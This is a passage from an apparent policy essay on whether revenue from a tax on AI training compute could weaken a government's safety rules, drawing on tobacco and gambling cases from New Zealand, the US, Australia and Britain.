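Faivre and Cen suggest that when the harm is hard to estimate, a government can set the rate below its best guess to limit the distortion of the market and still collect revenue. This is reasonable advice if the harm is moderate and the government can correct the rate later, but poor advice for a risk that might be catastrophic. At a rate of $30, developers would still use 70 units. If the true expected harm were $118 per unit, those units would do $8,260 of harm and be worth $4,550 to developers.

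The model probably also understates the problem at the top of the range. In it, every unit does the same harm, so cutting use from 100 units to 15 removes 85% of the danger. But under a high tax, developers would keep the units they value most. In AI these could be the largest frontier runs, which may carry most of the risk. A tax that cut use to 15 units might raise a good deal of money and leave most of the danger in place.

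### The cost of rules

A government's financial stake in the tax affects safety rules as well as the tax rate. Suppose it has set the tax at $65 per unit of compute, so developers use 35 units, and a safety regulator then proposes a cap of 15. The treasury would lose $65 on each of 20 units, for a total of $1,300, or 57% of its revenue from the tax.

The lost units were worth between $65 and $85 each to developers, or $1,500 in all. A government that placed no extra value on revenue would want the cap if each unit did more than $75 of harm. With μ at 0.5, the lost revenue counts for another $650, and the harm would have to exceed $107.50 per unit. If each unit did $80 of harm, the cap would leave society $100 better off, but a government with μ at 0.5 would still reject it.

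The government could recover some of the money by raising the tax at the same time. The last unit under the cap is worth $85 to its developer, so the government could charge $85 on all 15 units. It would still lose $1,000, instead of $1,300.

A finance ministry can support a higher tax rate but oppose stricter limits on training. Raising the rate increases revenue up to the revenue-maximizing rate, but at any positive rate, a cap that prevents taxed training reduces revenue. The government loses the tax on each unit of compute that the cap prevents, so a higher tax gives the ministry more reason to resist a cap on whatever training remains. It also gives the ministry more reason to resist a long safety review that delays a payment until the next budget year.

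### How dependence grows

So far we have held μ fixed, but it is likely to rise as the government finds uses for the money. If a levy raised $2 billion in its first year and its revenue doubled every year, it would raise $16 billion in its fourth. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the first year's revenue would come from 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training, roughly two runs of the size estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Frontier training compute has recently more than doubled each year.

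In the first year, the government could treat the $2 billion as a windfall and use it to repay debt. A safety rule that cut revenue by 57% would cost it $1.1 billion that it had never counted on. By the fourth year, programmes have staff and beneficiaries who rely on the $16 billion. The same rule would now cost $9.1 billion, and ministers would have to cut those programmes, borrow or raise another tax, even though the danger from a unit of training might be the same as before.

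The model represents this as a rise in μ. If each unit does $80 of harm, a government with a μ of zero charges $80. Its preferred rate falls to about $71 at a μ of 0.2 and to $65 at 0.5. At $65, developers use 35 units instead of 20, although officials have learned nothing new about the risk.

The government may also budget for growth in revenue from the tax. If it plans for another doubling in the fifth year, it will expect $32 billion. A safety policy that held training compute at its current level would keep revenue at $16 billion, leaving the budget $16 billion short. The finance ministry would see this shortfall as a crisis, even though the policy had succeeded in slowing training.

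Growing demand for compute can also strengthen the levy. If developers became willing to pay up to $200 for a unit instead of $100, the revenue-maximising rate would double to $100. A government with μ at 0.5 that expected $80 of harm per unit would then charge $90, more than the harm. Dependence on revenue always gives a government a reason to resist a cap on compute, but it lowers the tax rate only if the right rate for safety is above the revenue-maximising rate, which can rise as the market grows.

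AI itself could make a new source of revenue more valuable to governments. Irwin and colleagues note that automation threatens labour taxes, which are governments' largest source of revenue, and that multinational AI companies can avoid tax by moving their intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out how far labour taxes could stretch. In their model, α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people's work responds to the share of their pay that they keep after tax. The revenue-maximising tax on labour, and the most it can raise as a share of output, are:

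peak rate = 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α))

maximum revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5 and capital receives a third of income, the peak rate is 75% and raises half of output. If capital receives two thirds, the peak rate rises to 86% but raises only 29% of output. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that such a decline would tend to give governments a motive to look for other revenue. They also note that AI could enlarge the economy so much that workers' total earnings grow even as their share falls, in which case labour taxes might still raise more money than before.

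Governments may be short of money even if AI goes well. Gordon and Patel cite a study by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner in which AI improves the US budget in every scenario. Even in the best scenario, federal debt rises from 101% of GDP to about 126% over three decades, compared with 175% in the official projection. Gordon and Patel doubt that any of the proposed AI taxes would raise enough to make much difference to the debt, and they warn of a "fiscal illusion" in which lawmakers believe that a narrow tax has solved the problem. A single programme could still depend on a tax that is too small to fix the national budget.

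### A state that only wants revenue

*The Power to Tax* (1980), by Brennan and Buchanan, takes the most pessimistic view of government in this debate. Economists who studied taxation usually assumed that officials were free to choose policy and wanted to do good. Brennan and Buchanan also assumed that officials were free to choose, but they modelled the state as a "Leviathan" that raises as much revenue as it can, much as a monopolist sets a price to maximize profit. In their model, citizens have little control over the state's budgets once they have chosen a constitution, so Brennan and Buchanan argued that citizens should use the constitution to limit what the state may tax.

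In the illustration, this is a government with a very large μ. It would charge $50 regardless of the harm, so it would tax a harmless activity heavily and charge more than safety requires for an activity that did $30 of harm. It would never accept a ban, and its tax would leave half of even the most dangerous activity in place.

Critics understandably thought this picture of politics implausible, since voters remove governments and officials often care about the policies they run. Brennan and Buchanan found it somewhat plausible when budgets seemed uncontrollable, but they also defended it as a way to choose rules that protect people against the worst outcomes, even if most governments behave better. That is a sensible way to judge a safety levy, which might have to last through many governments. But it does not show how much the need for revenue would influence a real finance ministry, and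 a government with a moderate μ behaves very differently from a Leviathan.

### Why a well-meaning government might tax less than the harm

A benevolent government can also have a reason to set a corrective tax below the harm. The standard argument comes from Bovenberg and de Mooij's *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation* (1994). They were responding to economists who hoped for a "double dividend", in which a government taxes pollution and uses the money to cut income tax, making the environment cleaner and the economy more efficient.

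In Bovenberg and de Mooij's model, people work, pay tax on their wages and buy a clean good and a dirty one. The government raises the tax on the dirty good and uses the revenue to lower the tax on wages. People switch to the clean good, as intended, but this shrinks the base of the pollution tax, so the government can't cut the wage tax enough to compensate workers for higher prices. Their pay buys less, so they work a little less, and revenue from the wage tax falls too. If people work less when their real pay falls, the best pollution tax is lower than the harm from pollution. Bovenberg and de Mooij write that environmental quality "directly competes with other collective goods" for public money.

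The size of the reduction depends on the marginal cost of public funds, which is what it costs society to raise one more dollar of tax. In an example from *Pigou meets Mirrlees* (Jacobs and de Mooij, 2015), a tonne of carbon does $33 of harm and a dollar of public money costs society $1.30. Under the older theory, the tax should be $33 divided by 1.30, or about $25. That reduction is substantial, but it would not justify a merely symbolic tax.

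With the same numbers (*h* at 33 and μ at 0.3), the simple model gives a different answer, a tax of about $39. It counts all the revenue as a gain and leaves out the tax's own effect on wages and work, so it probably exaggerates how often the goal of raising revenue justifies a tax above the harm. When the harm is severe, both approaches give a tax below the harm.

The economist Don Fullerton explained in a comment, *Environmental levies and distortionary taxation* (1997), that the 1994 result concerns only the gap between the taxes on dirty and clean goods. A tax on wages works like an equal tax on everything people buy. If a government replaced its wage tax with a $10 tax on each good and kept the tax on the dirty good $25 higher, its total tax would be $35, more than the $33 of harm it causes.

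The 1994 model treats everyone as identical, but governments tax income largely because people's earnings differ. Jacobs and de Mooij later revised the theory more fundamentally by including those differences. They find that, in a well-designed tax system, the benefit of a more equal distribution exactly offsets the harm from discouraging work. A dollar of public money then costs society a dollar, so the corrective tax doesn't need to be set below the harm it targets. If the government can't adjust its general payments to citizens, the cost can be above or below a dollar, and the best corrective tax can be lower or higher than the harm.

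For a compute levy, whether μ is positive depends on the government's other policy choices. A government that can easily adjust its other taxes and payments has little reason to change the levy to raise revenue. One that has tied a popular programme to the levy, and can't find the money elsewhere, has made μ large. None of these models describes a few companies racing to build AI, so they are a better guide to the direction in which revenue needs push the tax rate than to the size of the effect.

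A lower tax rate does not always mean a weaker policy. Metcalf, in a paper also called *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation*, argues that the emphasis on tax rates is misguided. When a government needs more revenue, the best pollution tax can fall while the environment improves. Anyone checking whether a government has weakened a levy to raise money should therefore look at both the rate and how much of the harmful activity continues.

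## Did dependence on tobacco revenue weaken tobacco control?

Dependence on tobacco revenue weakened tobacco control in some cases, though the need for money was rarely the only cause. The clearest recent case is New Zealand, where a new government repealed a world-first tobacco law before its main measures took effect. The incoming finance minister had publicly linked the repeal to the budget.

### New Zealand's repeal

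New Zealand's parliament passed the law in December 2022. From July 2024, it would have cut the number of shops selling tobacco from about 6,000 to 600 or fewer. From April 2025, it would have cut the nicotine in smoked tobacco by almost 95%. From 2027, it would have permanently banned sales of smoked tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009.

Tobacco excise raised NZ$1.67 billion in 2022/23, according to the Ministry of Health's *Options to repeal amendments to the Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Act* (2024). That was roughly 1.6% of tax revenue, based on the NZ$104.5 billion total in Deloitte's *Budget at a glance* (2024). Most governments could replace that much revenue over time, but New Zealand's needed money quickly. The National Party had planned to pay for its promised tax cuts partly with a tax on foreign home buyers. New Zealand First, a coalition partner,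 forced it to drop that tax, which left a gap of NZ$740 million a year, the NZ Herald reported.

The day after National published its coalition deal, Nicola Willis, the incoming finance minister, said in a television interview that the smokefree law had "a significant impact on the government books, with about a billion dollars there". RNZ's *Smokefree law changes a 'completely backwards step'* (2023) reported this as an admission that the government was scrapping the law to fund tax cuts. The Treasury first estimated that repeal might add NZ$1.5 billion to revenue over four years, or about NZ$375 million a year, which would fill half of the gap.

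Ministers also gave other reasons for the repeal. RNZ's *Government defending the indefensible in scrapping smokefree efforts* (2023) reports that Willis said both coalition partners were "insistent" on it, and that she argued a few days later that the law would create a black market and encourage ram raids, in which thieves drive a car into a shop. The Cabinet paper gives similar reasons and lists the revenue under financial implications. Health officials had advised the minister that tobacco companies commonly exaggerate the illicit trade to oppose new rules, and that research the officials had commissioned had so far found the trade shrinking. They recommended keeping parts of the law, but Parliament repealed all three measures in February 2024.

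This is dilution through softer rules, while the tax rate itself kept rising with inflation. That combination fits the earlier model of a government that wants revenue.

Revenue alone cannot explain the government's tobacco policy, however, because the government also risked losing revenue by halving the tax on heated tobacco products, which warm tobacco without burning it. It set aside NZ$216 million for the possible cost, according to the Ministry of Health's *Reducing the excise duty on heated tobacco products*. In *HTP Change Aimed At Stopping Smoking*, Costello, the minister responsible, replied to critics that the government would lose that money only if many people quit smoking. *Puffing Policy* (2024), an essay on the repeal, accepts that the Treasury needs the excise but also points to ideology and industry lobbying.

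The previous government stood to lose the same revenue and passed the law anyway, perhaps partly because the cost was hard to see. The Treasury accidentally left the lost excise out of its forecasts for the 2023 budget, the NZ Herald later reported. The forecasts published just before the election did include the loss, so it was visible to the new coalition when it needed money.

Smoking also saves governments money on pensions, in addition to raising excise. A study described by the Public Health Communication Centre found that the law would have raised New Zealanders' incomes by NZ$46 billion in total by 2050, but left the government NZ$17 billion worse off, because people would have paid less excise and lived longer to collect their pensions. Since citizens would have gained much more than the government lost, a government could have covered the loss with other taxes and still left people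 better off, though it would have had to defend those taxes to voters.

David Seymour, leader of the coalition party ACT, joked about this arithmetic in London in 2025, calling smokers "fiscal heroes" and saying, "If you want to save your country's balance sheet, light up" (*Seymour got a laugh in London*, 2025). He also called the generational ban "quite evil, in a way", so he would presumably have opposed it even if it had cost the government nothing.

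Critics of the repeal cited modelling that predicted about 1,000 extra deaths over a decade. *Are we there yet?* (Ball, Hoek and colleagues, 2025) reports that daily smoking among adults fell to 6.8% in 2022/23 and has changed little since. The repeal cannot explain much of that plateau, because the limit on shops would not have started until July 2024 and the nicotine limit would have applied for only the last few months of the period. The repeal's main effects on smoking would come later.

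### American states and the tobacco settlement

American states have depended on tobacco money for much longer. In 1998, 46 of them settled lawsuits against the four largest cigarette companies over the cost of treating sick smokers. The Master Settlement Agreement limited the companies' advertising and required them to make annual payments indefinitely. Experts expected the payments to exceed $200 billion in the first 25 years.

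The payments shrink as the companies ship fewer cigarettes. The legal scholar Haile (2011), in *Sin Taxes*, sets out the formula:

reduction = base payment × 0.98 × (1 − actual shipments / 1997 shipments)

The base payment has been $9 billion a year since 2018, and the companies shipped about 476 billion cigarettes in 1997. The states therefore lose a combined 37 cents or so for every pack of 20 the companies no longer ship, before other adjustments. They also lose their own tax on the pack. Haile argues that the agreement gave the states and the companies a shared interest in keeping sales up.

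The settlement gives any one state only a weak reason to protect cigarette sales, though. Payments depend on national shipments, so a state that receives 5% of the money would lose about two cents in settlement payments for each pack that its anti-smoking campaign kept people from buying. It would also lose all of its own cigarette tax on that pack, which gives it a much stronger reason to protect sales.

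The states collected $15.6 billion from tobacco taxes and $8.2 billion from the settlement in 2008. They faced a combined budget gap of $166 billion in fiscal year 2010, so few could have easily given up tobacco money. Many had already used it to balance their budgets. Between 2000 and 2005, the states put 22.9% of their settlement money towards budget shortfalls and 3.5% towards tobacco control. Idaho used more than 90% of its 2003 payment to fill its budget gap.

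Tobacco prevention is still short of money. US states are spending $728.6 million in fiscal year 2026 on programmes to prevent smoking and help people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. That is 3.4% of their $21.7 billion in tobacco taxes and settlement payments, and 22% of what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. Only Maine spends the recommended amount.

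The safety measure here is a set of prevention programmes rather than a rule. The dilution is closest to lax enforcement, because the states kept their health goals but did not pay for the work. The yearly figures in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending* suggest that budget pressure was a major reason for the cuts. Spending fell by 28% between 2002 and 2005 and by 36% between 2008 and 2012, both periods when state budgets were weak. But only three states spent anything on prevention before the settlement, so tobacco money also helped to create these programmes.

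States could have spent little on prevention because they wanted people to keep smoking, or simply because they preferred to spend the money on something else, such as schools. Tobacco bonds offer a way to separate the two explanations. Many states sold their rights to future settlement payments to investors for cash. If people then smoked less, the investors bore most of the loss, so these states had less reason to protect cigarette sales. If protecting sales was the motive for low spending, states that sold their payments should have spent more on prevention than other states.

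*Tobacco Securitization & Public Spending* (Johnson, Kioko and Abbas, 2013) found that states that had issued bonds backed by their tobacco settlement income spent significantly less on tobacco control than states that had not. If dependence on tobacco revenue weakened control, the issuers should have spent more, because they had sold some of their stake in future cigarette sales. The most likely explanation is that states in financial trouble both sold their future income and cut prevention. This is an imperfect test, because issuers also had less settlement money left to spend and still had a stake in cigarette taxes. Even so, it suggests that a shortage of money did more damage than a wish to keep sales high.

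A study quoted in Citizens Against Government Waste's *Up In Smoke* found that states with higher settlement payments had weaker tobacco control. The payments may have weakened it, but states with more smokers may have received larger payments and had weaker rules from the start.

The states' reliance on tobacco money did not stop smoking from falling. In June 2026, a body that Nassau County, New York, had set up to issue tobacco bonds missed a $36 million payment, the first default in an $80 billion market, according to Bloomberg's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026). It defaulted because cigarette sales had fallen much faster than the bonds' designers expected. Some of the decline came from smokers who switched to vaping.

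### The Philip Morris appeal bond

The most direct evidence that settlement money influenced American officials comes from a lawsuit. In March 2003, an Illinois judge ruled in *Price v. Philip Morris* that the company had misled smokers about "light" cigarettes, and ordered it to pay $10.1 billion. To appeal, Philip Morris had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee payment if the appeal failed. The company warned that posting the bond might make it miss its $2.6 billion settlement payment to the states on 15 April.

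The attorneys general of 37 states and territories asked the judge to lower the bond. They argued in their brief that a missed payment would cause "a substantial, immediate, and unexpected revenue shortfall". California alone stood to lose $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. The judge reduced the bond to a $6 billion note and $800 million in cash. Several states later capped the bonds that tobacco companies must post, and Kansas set its cap at $25 million.

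Here the officials put the fiscal motive in writing and acted on it within weeks. The result was softer legal rules for a company that a court had just found liable for deceiving smokers. The attorneys general had a reasonable defence. A press release from the Washington State Office of the Attorney General said they were protecting "innocent third parties", including people who relied on health programmes, and that more than half of that year's settlement money was going to public health. California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision* reported that they also threatened to sue Philip Morris if it missed the payment. If the bond had driven the company into bankruptcy, the smokers who won the case might not have been paid either.

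But the more health programmes relied on Philip Morris, the stronger the public-health argument for protecting it became.

Haile notes that seven of the states that stayed out of the brief had already sold some or all of their settlement payments. This fits the theory that selling the payments weakens the motive to defend the company. The evidence is weak, though, because Haile also lists Washington, one of the states behind the brief, among those that issued tobacco bonds. The case could have made little difference to smoking. The Illinois Supreme Court finally dismissed it on procedural grounds in 2015, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Price, et al. v. Philip Morris, Inc*.

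### Governments that own cigarette companies

A government that owns a cigarette company earns profits as well as taxes when people smoke. At least 17 countries own part of a domestic tobacco company, according to *The public-health dilemma of state-owned tobacco companies* (2025) by The Examination, a health news organisation. The Examination reports in a related investigation that these companies and Taiwan's make more than half of the world's cigarettes.

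China has the closest ties between regulator and seller. Its tobacco regulator and its national tobacco company are in practice one organisation, so the officials who would have to restrict cigarettes also run the business that sells them. Japan's finance ministry, which is responsible for the budget, collects both tobacco tax and dividends from its large stake in Japan Tobacco. Both countries have joined the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. Murphy and Crossley (2019), in *Smoking cessation*, write that in these two countries, industry efforts to keep selling tobacco typically take the form of "shadowy dialogues between government officials". Any weakening of tobacco control there would mostly come through softer rules, and would be hard to trace because the bargaining happens inside the state.

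Ethiopia is an example of such a conflict. It signed the treaty in 2004, but its parliament took 11 years to pass the necessary law. At the time, the government owned the country's only tobacco producer and defended it as a source of tax revenue and jobs. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists this ownership and a lack of political commitment among the causes of the delay. *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam* (Higashi, Khuong and colleagues, 2011) describes how Vietnam's health, trade and finance ministries all had a say in a proposed tobacco law while the state owned most of the industry.

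But slow progress in a country with a state tobacco company does not show that ownership caused it. Hogg, Hill and Collin (2016), in *State-ownership of tobacco industry*, reviewed the research on whether ownership hinders control and found three competing views. One is that a government that relies on tobacco income will always be reluctant to reduce it. A more hopeful view is that ownership gives a government a "tremendous opportunity" to control the industry, since it can give orders to a company it owns. They use China and Thailand to show how much depends on how a government arranges its institutions.

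Thailand may be a counterexample. It has a state cigarette maker, but its tobacco rules are comparatively strict and its health officials do not run the company. If this separation explains the difference from China, the danger in China comes less from the state's income than from making one body responsible for both selling tobacco and restraining it. Two countries that differ in many other ways are too few to establish this.

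A wider comparison also gives little support to the idea that state ownership is decisive. *Contradictions and Conflicts* found no clear differences in health policy between countries with significant state ownership of tobacco companies and those without it, according to FinChannel. Ownership may therefore do little harm, but the comparison does not include any government without a financial stake in tobacco, because governments that don't own a tobacco company still collect tobacco tax. A government that sold its company would lose the dividends but keep the tax revenue, and the new private owner would have a strong incentive to lobby for higher sales.

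### When higher taxes cut smoking and raise money

The need for revenue can also strengthen tobacco control, because a higher tax usually both improves health and raises more revenue. Haile cites estimates that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes reduces consumption by 3–6%. Suppose a pack costs $8 and the government adds 80 cents of tax, which raises the price by 10%. The table shows how revenue changes if the tax originally made up $2 or $6 of the price.

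| Fall in legal sales | Change in revenue if the tax was $2 | Change in revenue if the tax was $6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | up 36% | up 10% |
| 6% | up 32% | up 7% |
| 15% | up 19% | down 4% |

Under the usual estimates, the government gains money in both cases while people smoke less. This helps explain why 16 American states raised tobacco taxes in their 2009 legislative sessions, when they badly needed revenue. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids makes the same argument today, projecting that if every state raised its cigarette tax by $1.50 a pack, about 860,000 adults would quit and the states would collect over $6 billion more within a year.

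Between 2010 and 2020, New Zealand repeatedly raised its tobacco tax by 10% a year. Ten such rises multiply a tax by about 2.6. The share of adults who smoked daily fell from 16.4% in 2011/12 to 8% in 2021/22, and an evaluation for the health ministry found that the tax had helped some groups to quit. Revenue was still NZ$1.98 billion in 2018/19, but fell by 16% over the next four years as fewer people smoked. The tax therefore reduced smoking while raising substantial revenue for years, but it could not do both indefinitely.

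New Zealand's governments were willing to raise the tobacco tax year after year and to let revenue decline gradually as people quit. They had much more difficulty with the since-repealed law, which would have made revenue fall suddenly.

### Illicit trade

A high tax also gives people a reason to buy untaxed, illegal cigarettes. In the last row of the table, legal sales fall by 15% and the government with the higher tax loses money. If total smoking fell by only 5% and smuggled cigarettes replaced the rest of the lost sales, most of the drop in legal sales would bring no health benefit.

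Falling revenue can therefore mean that people have quit or that they have stopped paying the tax. In Britain, Christopher Snowdon of the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs says in *IEA Responds to ASH Report* that legal tobacco sales have fallen by 45% since 2021 and that growing numbers of people buy on the black market. But some of that fall comes from people who quit or took up vaping, so the 45% does not measure the illegal trade. In New Zealand, revenue fell alongside a clear drop in smoking, and officials saw signs that illicit trade was shrinking.

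Australia is the strongest example of the limits of high tax rates. It taxes cigarettes very heavily, and in recent years its black market has grown while its excise revenue has fallen. Some critics want a lower rate to bring smokers back to legal shops.

A modest tax cut might achieve little. Suppose a legal pack costs $40, including $30 of tax, and an illegal pack costs $15. If the government halved the tax, the legal pack would still cost $25, or $10 more than the illegal one. Legal sales would have to double for the treasury to break even, and everyone who already bought legally would have less reason to quit. A larger cut could bring more smokers back to legal cigarettes, but they would pay less than they do now only if the legal price fell below the illegal price they currently pay. The main harm to health would be among people whom the high price still deters.

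Stricter enforcement would instead make illegal cigarettes scarcer and more expensive, which helps both revenue and health. A treasury losing billions to smugglers has good reason to pay for that enforcement. Falling receipts from a compute levy would be as hard to interpret as falling tobacco receipts, since developers might be training less, hiding runs or moving them abroad.

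## Did dependence on gambling revenue weaken protection for gamblers?

Dependence on gambling revenue has probably slowed protection for gamblers in several places, though the evidence is rarely as direct as the New Zealand finance minister's remark about smoking. The conflict between revenue and protection is also stronger for gambling than for tobacco. A higher cigarette tax can cut smoking and raise money at the same time, but a rule that stops people with gambling problems from losing more than they can afford reduces government revenue, because so much gambling revenue comes from them.

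### How much comes from people with gambling problems?

People with gambling problems are a small minority but account for a much larger share of losses, which varies by game. In Britain, 2.4% of adults scored as problem gamblers on a standard questionnaire in 2025, SBC News (2026) reports. The best recent figure for gaming machines comes from the Australian state of Victoria. People who met the criteria for problem gambling accounted for two thirds of the A$3.4 billion lost on machines there in 2022–23, according to the Victorian Government's *Losses by gambling product and risk status* (2025). Lotteries and scratchcards had far more players but accounted for 10% of all gambling losses.

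Estimates for all gambling together are lower. In Finland, the 2.8% of gamblers with gambling problems accounted for 18.8% of spending, according to *Socio-Demographic Factors, Gambling Behaviour, and the Level of Gambling Expenditure* (Grönroos, Kouvonen and colleagues, 2021), as reported in a systematic review, *Gambling consumption and harm*. Two older Canadian studies found higher shares, according to a summary by the American campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling.

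| Place and type of gambling | Share of losses from problem gamblers | Fall in revenue if their losses halved |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria, gaming machines | 67% | 33% |
| Ontario, gaming machines | 60% | 30% |
| Nova Scotia, gaming machines | 53% | 27% |
| Ontario, all gambling | 35% | 18% |
| Finland, all gambling | 19% | 9% |

The figures in the last column hold if everyone else gambles as before and the government takes the same cut of every dollar lost. In that case, a measure that halved the losses of Victoria's problem gamblers would cost the state a third of its machine revenue. Halving problem gamblers' losses across all Finnish gambling would cost Finland less than a tenth of its gambling revenue.

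These shares are uncertain because people are bad at reporting what they lose. In British Columbia, the gambling spending households reported between 2010 and 2016 came to only about a tenth of the provincial gambling corporation's revenue, according to *Royally Flushed*, a critical study by the Canadian think tank Cardus. If problem gamblers under-report more than others do, surveys understate their share.

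The amount of revenue at stake also depends on who counts as a problem gambler. *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers* quotes a World Health Organization estimate that people gambling at harmful levels account for around 60% of losses worldwide. That group may be wider than the one the questionnaires identify. In *Gambling and public health*, Wardle, Reith and colleagues cite Australian research in which up to 85% of the harm fell on people below the threshold for problem gambling. A government that protected these people as well would give up still more revenue.

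### Australia's gaming machines

Australians lose more per adult on gambling than people in any other country. Their state and territory governments collected about A$9 billion in gambling taxes in 2022–23, or 8% of their tax revenue, according to *A better bet*, a report for the Grattan Institute think tank (Sathanapally, Griffiths and Baldwin 2024). On average, governments take 31 cents of each dollar lost on gaming machines. At that rate, the roughly A$12 billion lost on the machines in 2020–21 brought in A$3.7 billion, or roughly 3% of state taxes.

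States loosened their gambling laws in the 1990s partly to raise revenue. Sathanapally and colleagues say regulation is still weak mainly because states rely on that revenue and because the industry has political power, which they consider the more important reason.

The best-known defeat for reform supports that ranking. After the 2010 federal election, Julia Gillard's minority government promised the independent MP Andrew Wilkie that it would require gambling-machine players to set a loss limit before they started, a system known as mandatory pre-commitment. Voters liked the idea, but pubs and clubs with machines campaigned against it in marginal seats, with billboards naming local MPs. They reportedly had A$40 million to spend and had spent only A$3.5 million when the government gave up in early 2012. Taxes on the machines go to the states, so the federal government had little revenue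 of its own to protect.

Federal policy on advertising has followed a similar course. In 2023, a parliamentary inquiry with support from several parties recommended a complete ban on gambling advertising. Three years later, the government was instead promoting a register for opting out of the advertisements (Evans, 2026, *Australian government pushes last-minute opt-out gambling ad register despite inquiry warnings*). Television networks and sports leagues, which earn money from the advertisements, led the resistance to a ban. Their dependence on gambling money may have affected the policy more than any government's dependence on gambling revenue.

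The states do have a direct stake in gambling revenue, and New South Wales has almost as many gambling machines as the rest of the country combined. Before three elections, parties that went on to govern the state signed agreements with its club lobby not to adopt policies that threatened the clubs' gambling revenue. The agreements are unusually clear evidence of a promise to protect revenue, but they don't show how much the treasury's interest mattered, because protecting the clubs' revenue would also have protected the state's share.

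Western Australia allows gambling machines only at Perth's casino, so it earns nothing from machines in pubs and clubs. It has kept that rule for decades while other states let machines spread. Severe gambling harm is less common there. This is what we would expect if revenue made governments reluctant to act, but Western Australia also has no pubs and clubs lobbying to keep their machines, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of revenue from the effect of lobbying.

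New South Wales may now be changing course. In August 2026 its government announced reforms centred on protecting players, according to *New South Wales government prioritising player protection in sweeping gambling reform proposals* (Goldsmith, 2026). *Australia's NSW regulator eyeing ClubGRANTS pokies funding scheme exit* (Evans, 2026) reports that a scheme that passes money from the clubs' machines to community causes is also under pressure. Such schemes give charities and sports teams, which neither own the machines nor collect the tax, a reason to want the machines to stay.

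### Tasmania's loss-limit card

Tasmania came closest to strictly limiting losses on gambling machines. In 2022, on its regulator's advice, the government promised a compulsory player card with default loss limits of A$100 a day, A$500 a month and A$5,000 a year. People could have raised these limits only by showing they could afford to lose more. The government delayed the card, then put it on hold in late 2024.

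The card would probably have worked. Deloitte's *Social and Economic Impact of Electronic Gaming Machine (EGM) Reform* (2025) estimated that it would cut machine players' spending on gambling by 23–46%, even allowing for some of them switching to other games. Playing by card makes it easier to spend, but the limits would have prevented almost all of the extra spending. The study projected that Tasmania's economy would gain A$230 million by 2030 in its central scenario, because people would spend the money elsewhere and miss less work.

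The study left out the effect on tax revenue. Tasmania's gambling taxes averaged A$89–99 million a year over a decade, about 55% from gaming machines, according to Tasmanian Times' *Fifth Social and Economic Impact Study of Gambling in Tasmania 2021*. If machine taxes fell in proportion to players' spending, the state would lose roughly A$11–25 million a year. Deloitte expected the reform to save only A$4–11 million on health, policing and other public services. Taxes on the larger economy would recover some of the difference, but the treasury could still have lost money on a reform that left Tasmanians better off. New Zealand's treasury faced the same problem with the country's smokefree law.

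There is no direct evidence that this loss decided the matter. According to Pulse Tasmania, ministers spoke of balance, complexity and the cost of introducing the card. Critics quoted in AAP's *Shelving of poker machine reforms 'sickening'* called the decision a win for the gambling lobby. Gambling interests had supplied nearly 90% of the governing Liberals' declared donations in the 2018 election, after the opposition proposed removing machines from pubs and clubs.

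The replacement was weaker, whatever the motive. In January 2026 the treasurer, who is also the minister the gambling regulator answers to, announced a package that would allow cash machines in pubs and clubs and use facial recognition to identify people who had banned themselves from gambling. The state's regulator, the Tasmanian Liquor and Gaming Commission (2026), wrote to the treasurer that it had no evidence that any of the measures would reduce harm. It said the government had not consulted it and warned that many of the measures would "take Tasmania backwards from where it currently is". Under the existing rules, players could withdraw A$200 a day at a venue, and the cash machines would add A$400. Only 439 people were on the exclusion lists that facial recognition would be used to enforce.

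In June 2026 the government formally withdrew its instruction to introduce the card, according to *Rockliff Government Formally Abandons Nation Leading Pokies Mandatory Pre-Commitment Card* (Webb, 2026), a statement by an independent member of the state parliament who opposed the decision. This diluted protection through softer rules. The minister in charge of protecting gamblers was also in charge of the budget at the time, which makes a fiscal motive plausible, but the case for the lobby's influence is at least as strong.

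Other governments that collect gambling revenue are moving to strengthen protection. A bill introduced in the Australian Capital Territory in October 2026 would require everyone who plays gambling machines to have a verified account and a loss limit, and would ban ATMs at venues (Tupikova, 2026, *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues*). The bill is only a proposal, as Tasmania's card was in 2022.

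### Britain replaces the money

In May 2018 the British government announced that it would cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, fast electronic roulette machines in betting shops, from £100 to £2. It openly made up for the lost tax by raising the duty on online casino games from 15% to 21% of what companies won from their customers. Wardle and colleagues see this as a sign of the Treasury's political power, because a measure to protect gamblers had to be revenue-neutral.

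The Treasury's condition did not weaken the rule, and it may have made the rule easier to pass. The main dispute was over timing. The October 2018 budget scheduled the £2 limit for October 2019. The sports minister, Tracey Crouch, resigned over the delay, and a revolt among MPs led the government to bring the date forward to April 2019. Giving bookmakers time to adjust is a better explanation for the delay than revenue, since the higher duty was due to start at the same time as the lower stake.

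However, Britain protected machine gamblers by drawing more money from online casino players, another group at high risk. The extra duty was six pence for each £1 lost online, so replacing £1 of machine tax took about £17 of online losses, if gambling companies and their customers didn't change their behaviour. The higher duty gave the government a larger financial stake in online casino games, and that stake grew again when the duty rose to 40% in April 2026. Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling*, estimate that gambling disorder could affect 15.8% of the adults who play online casino games or slots.

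Britain could also afford the change more easily than an Australian state. Gambling taxes brought in about £3 billion a year, well under 1% of the country's tax revenue, when van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues (2021) reviewed the industry's arguments in *A public health approach to gambling regulation*. They also note that the stake limit did not bring mass job losses. A similar bargain for a compute levy would mean raising new revenue, preferably from something other than compute, on the day a cap on training took effect.

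### The dispute over Britain's gambling levy

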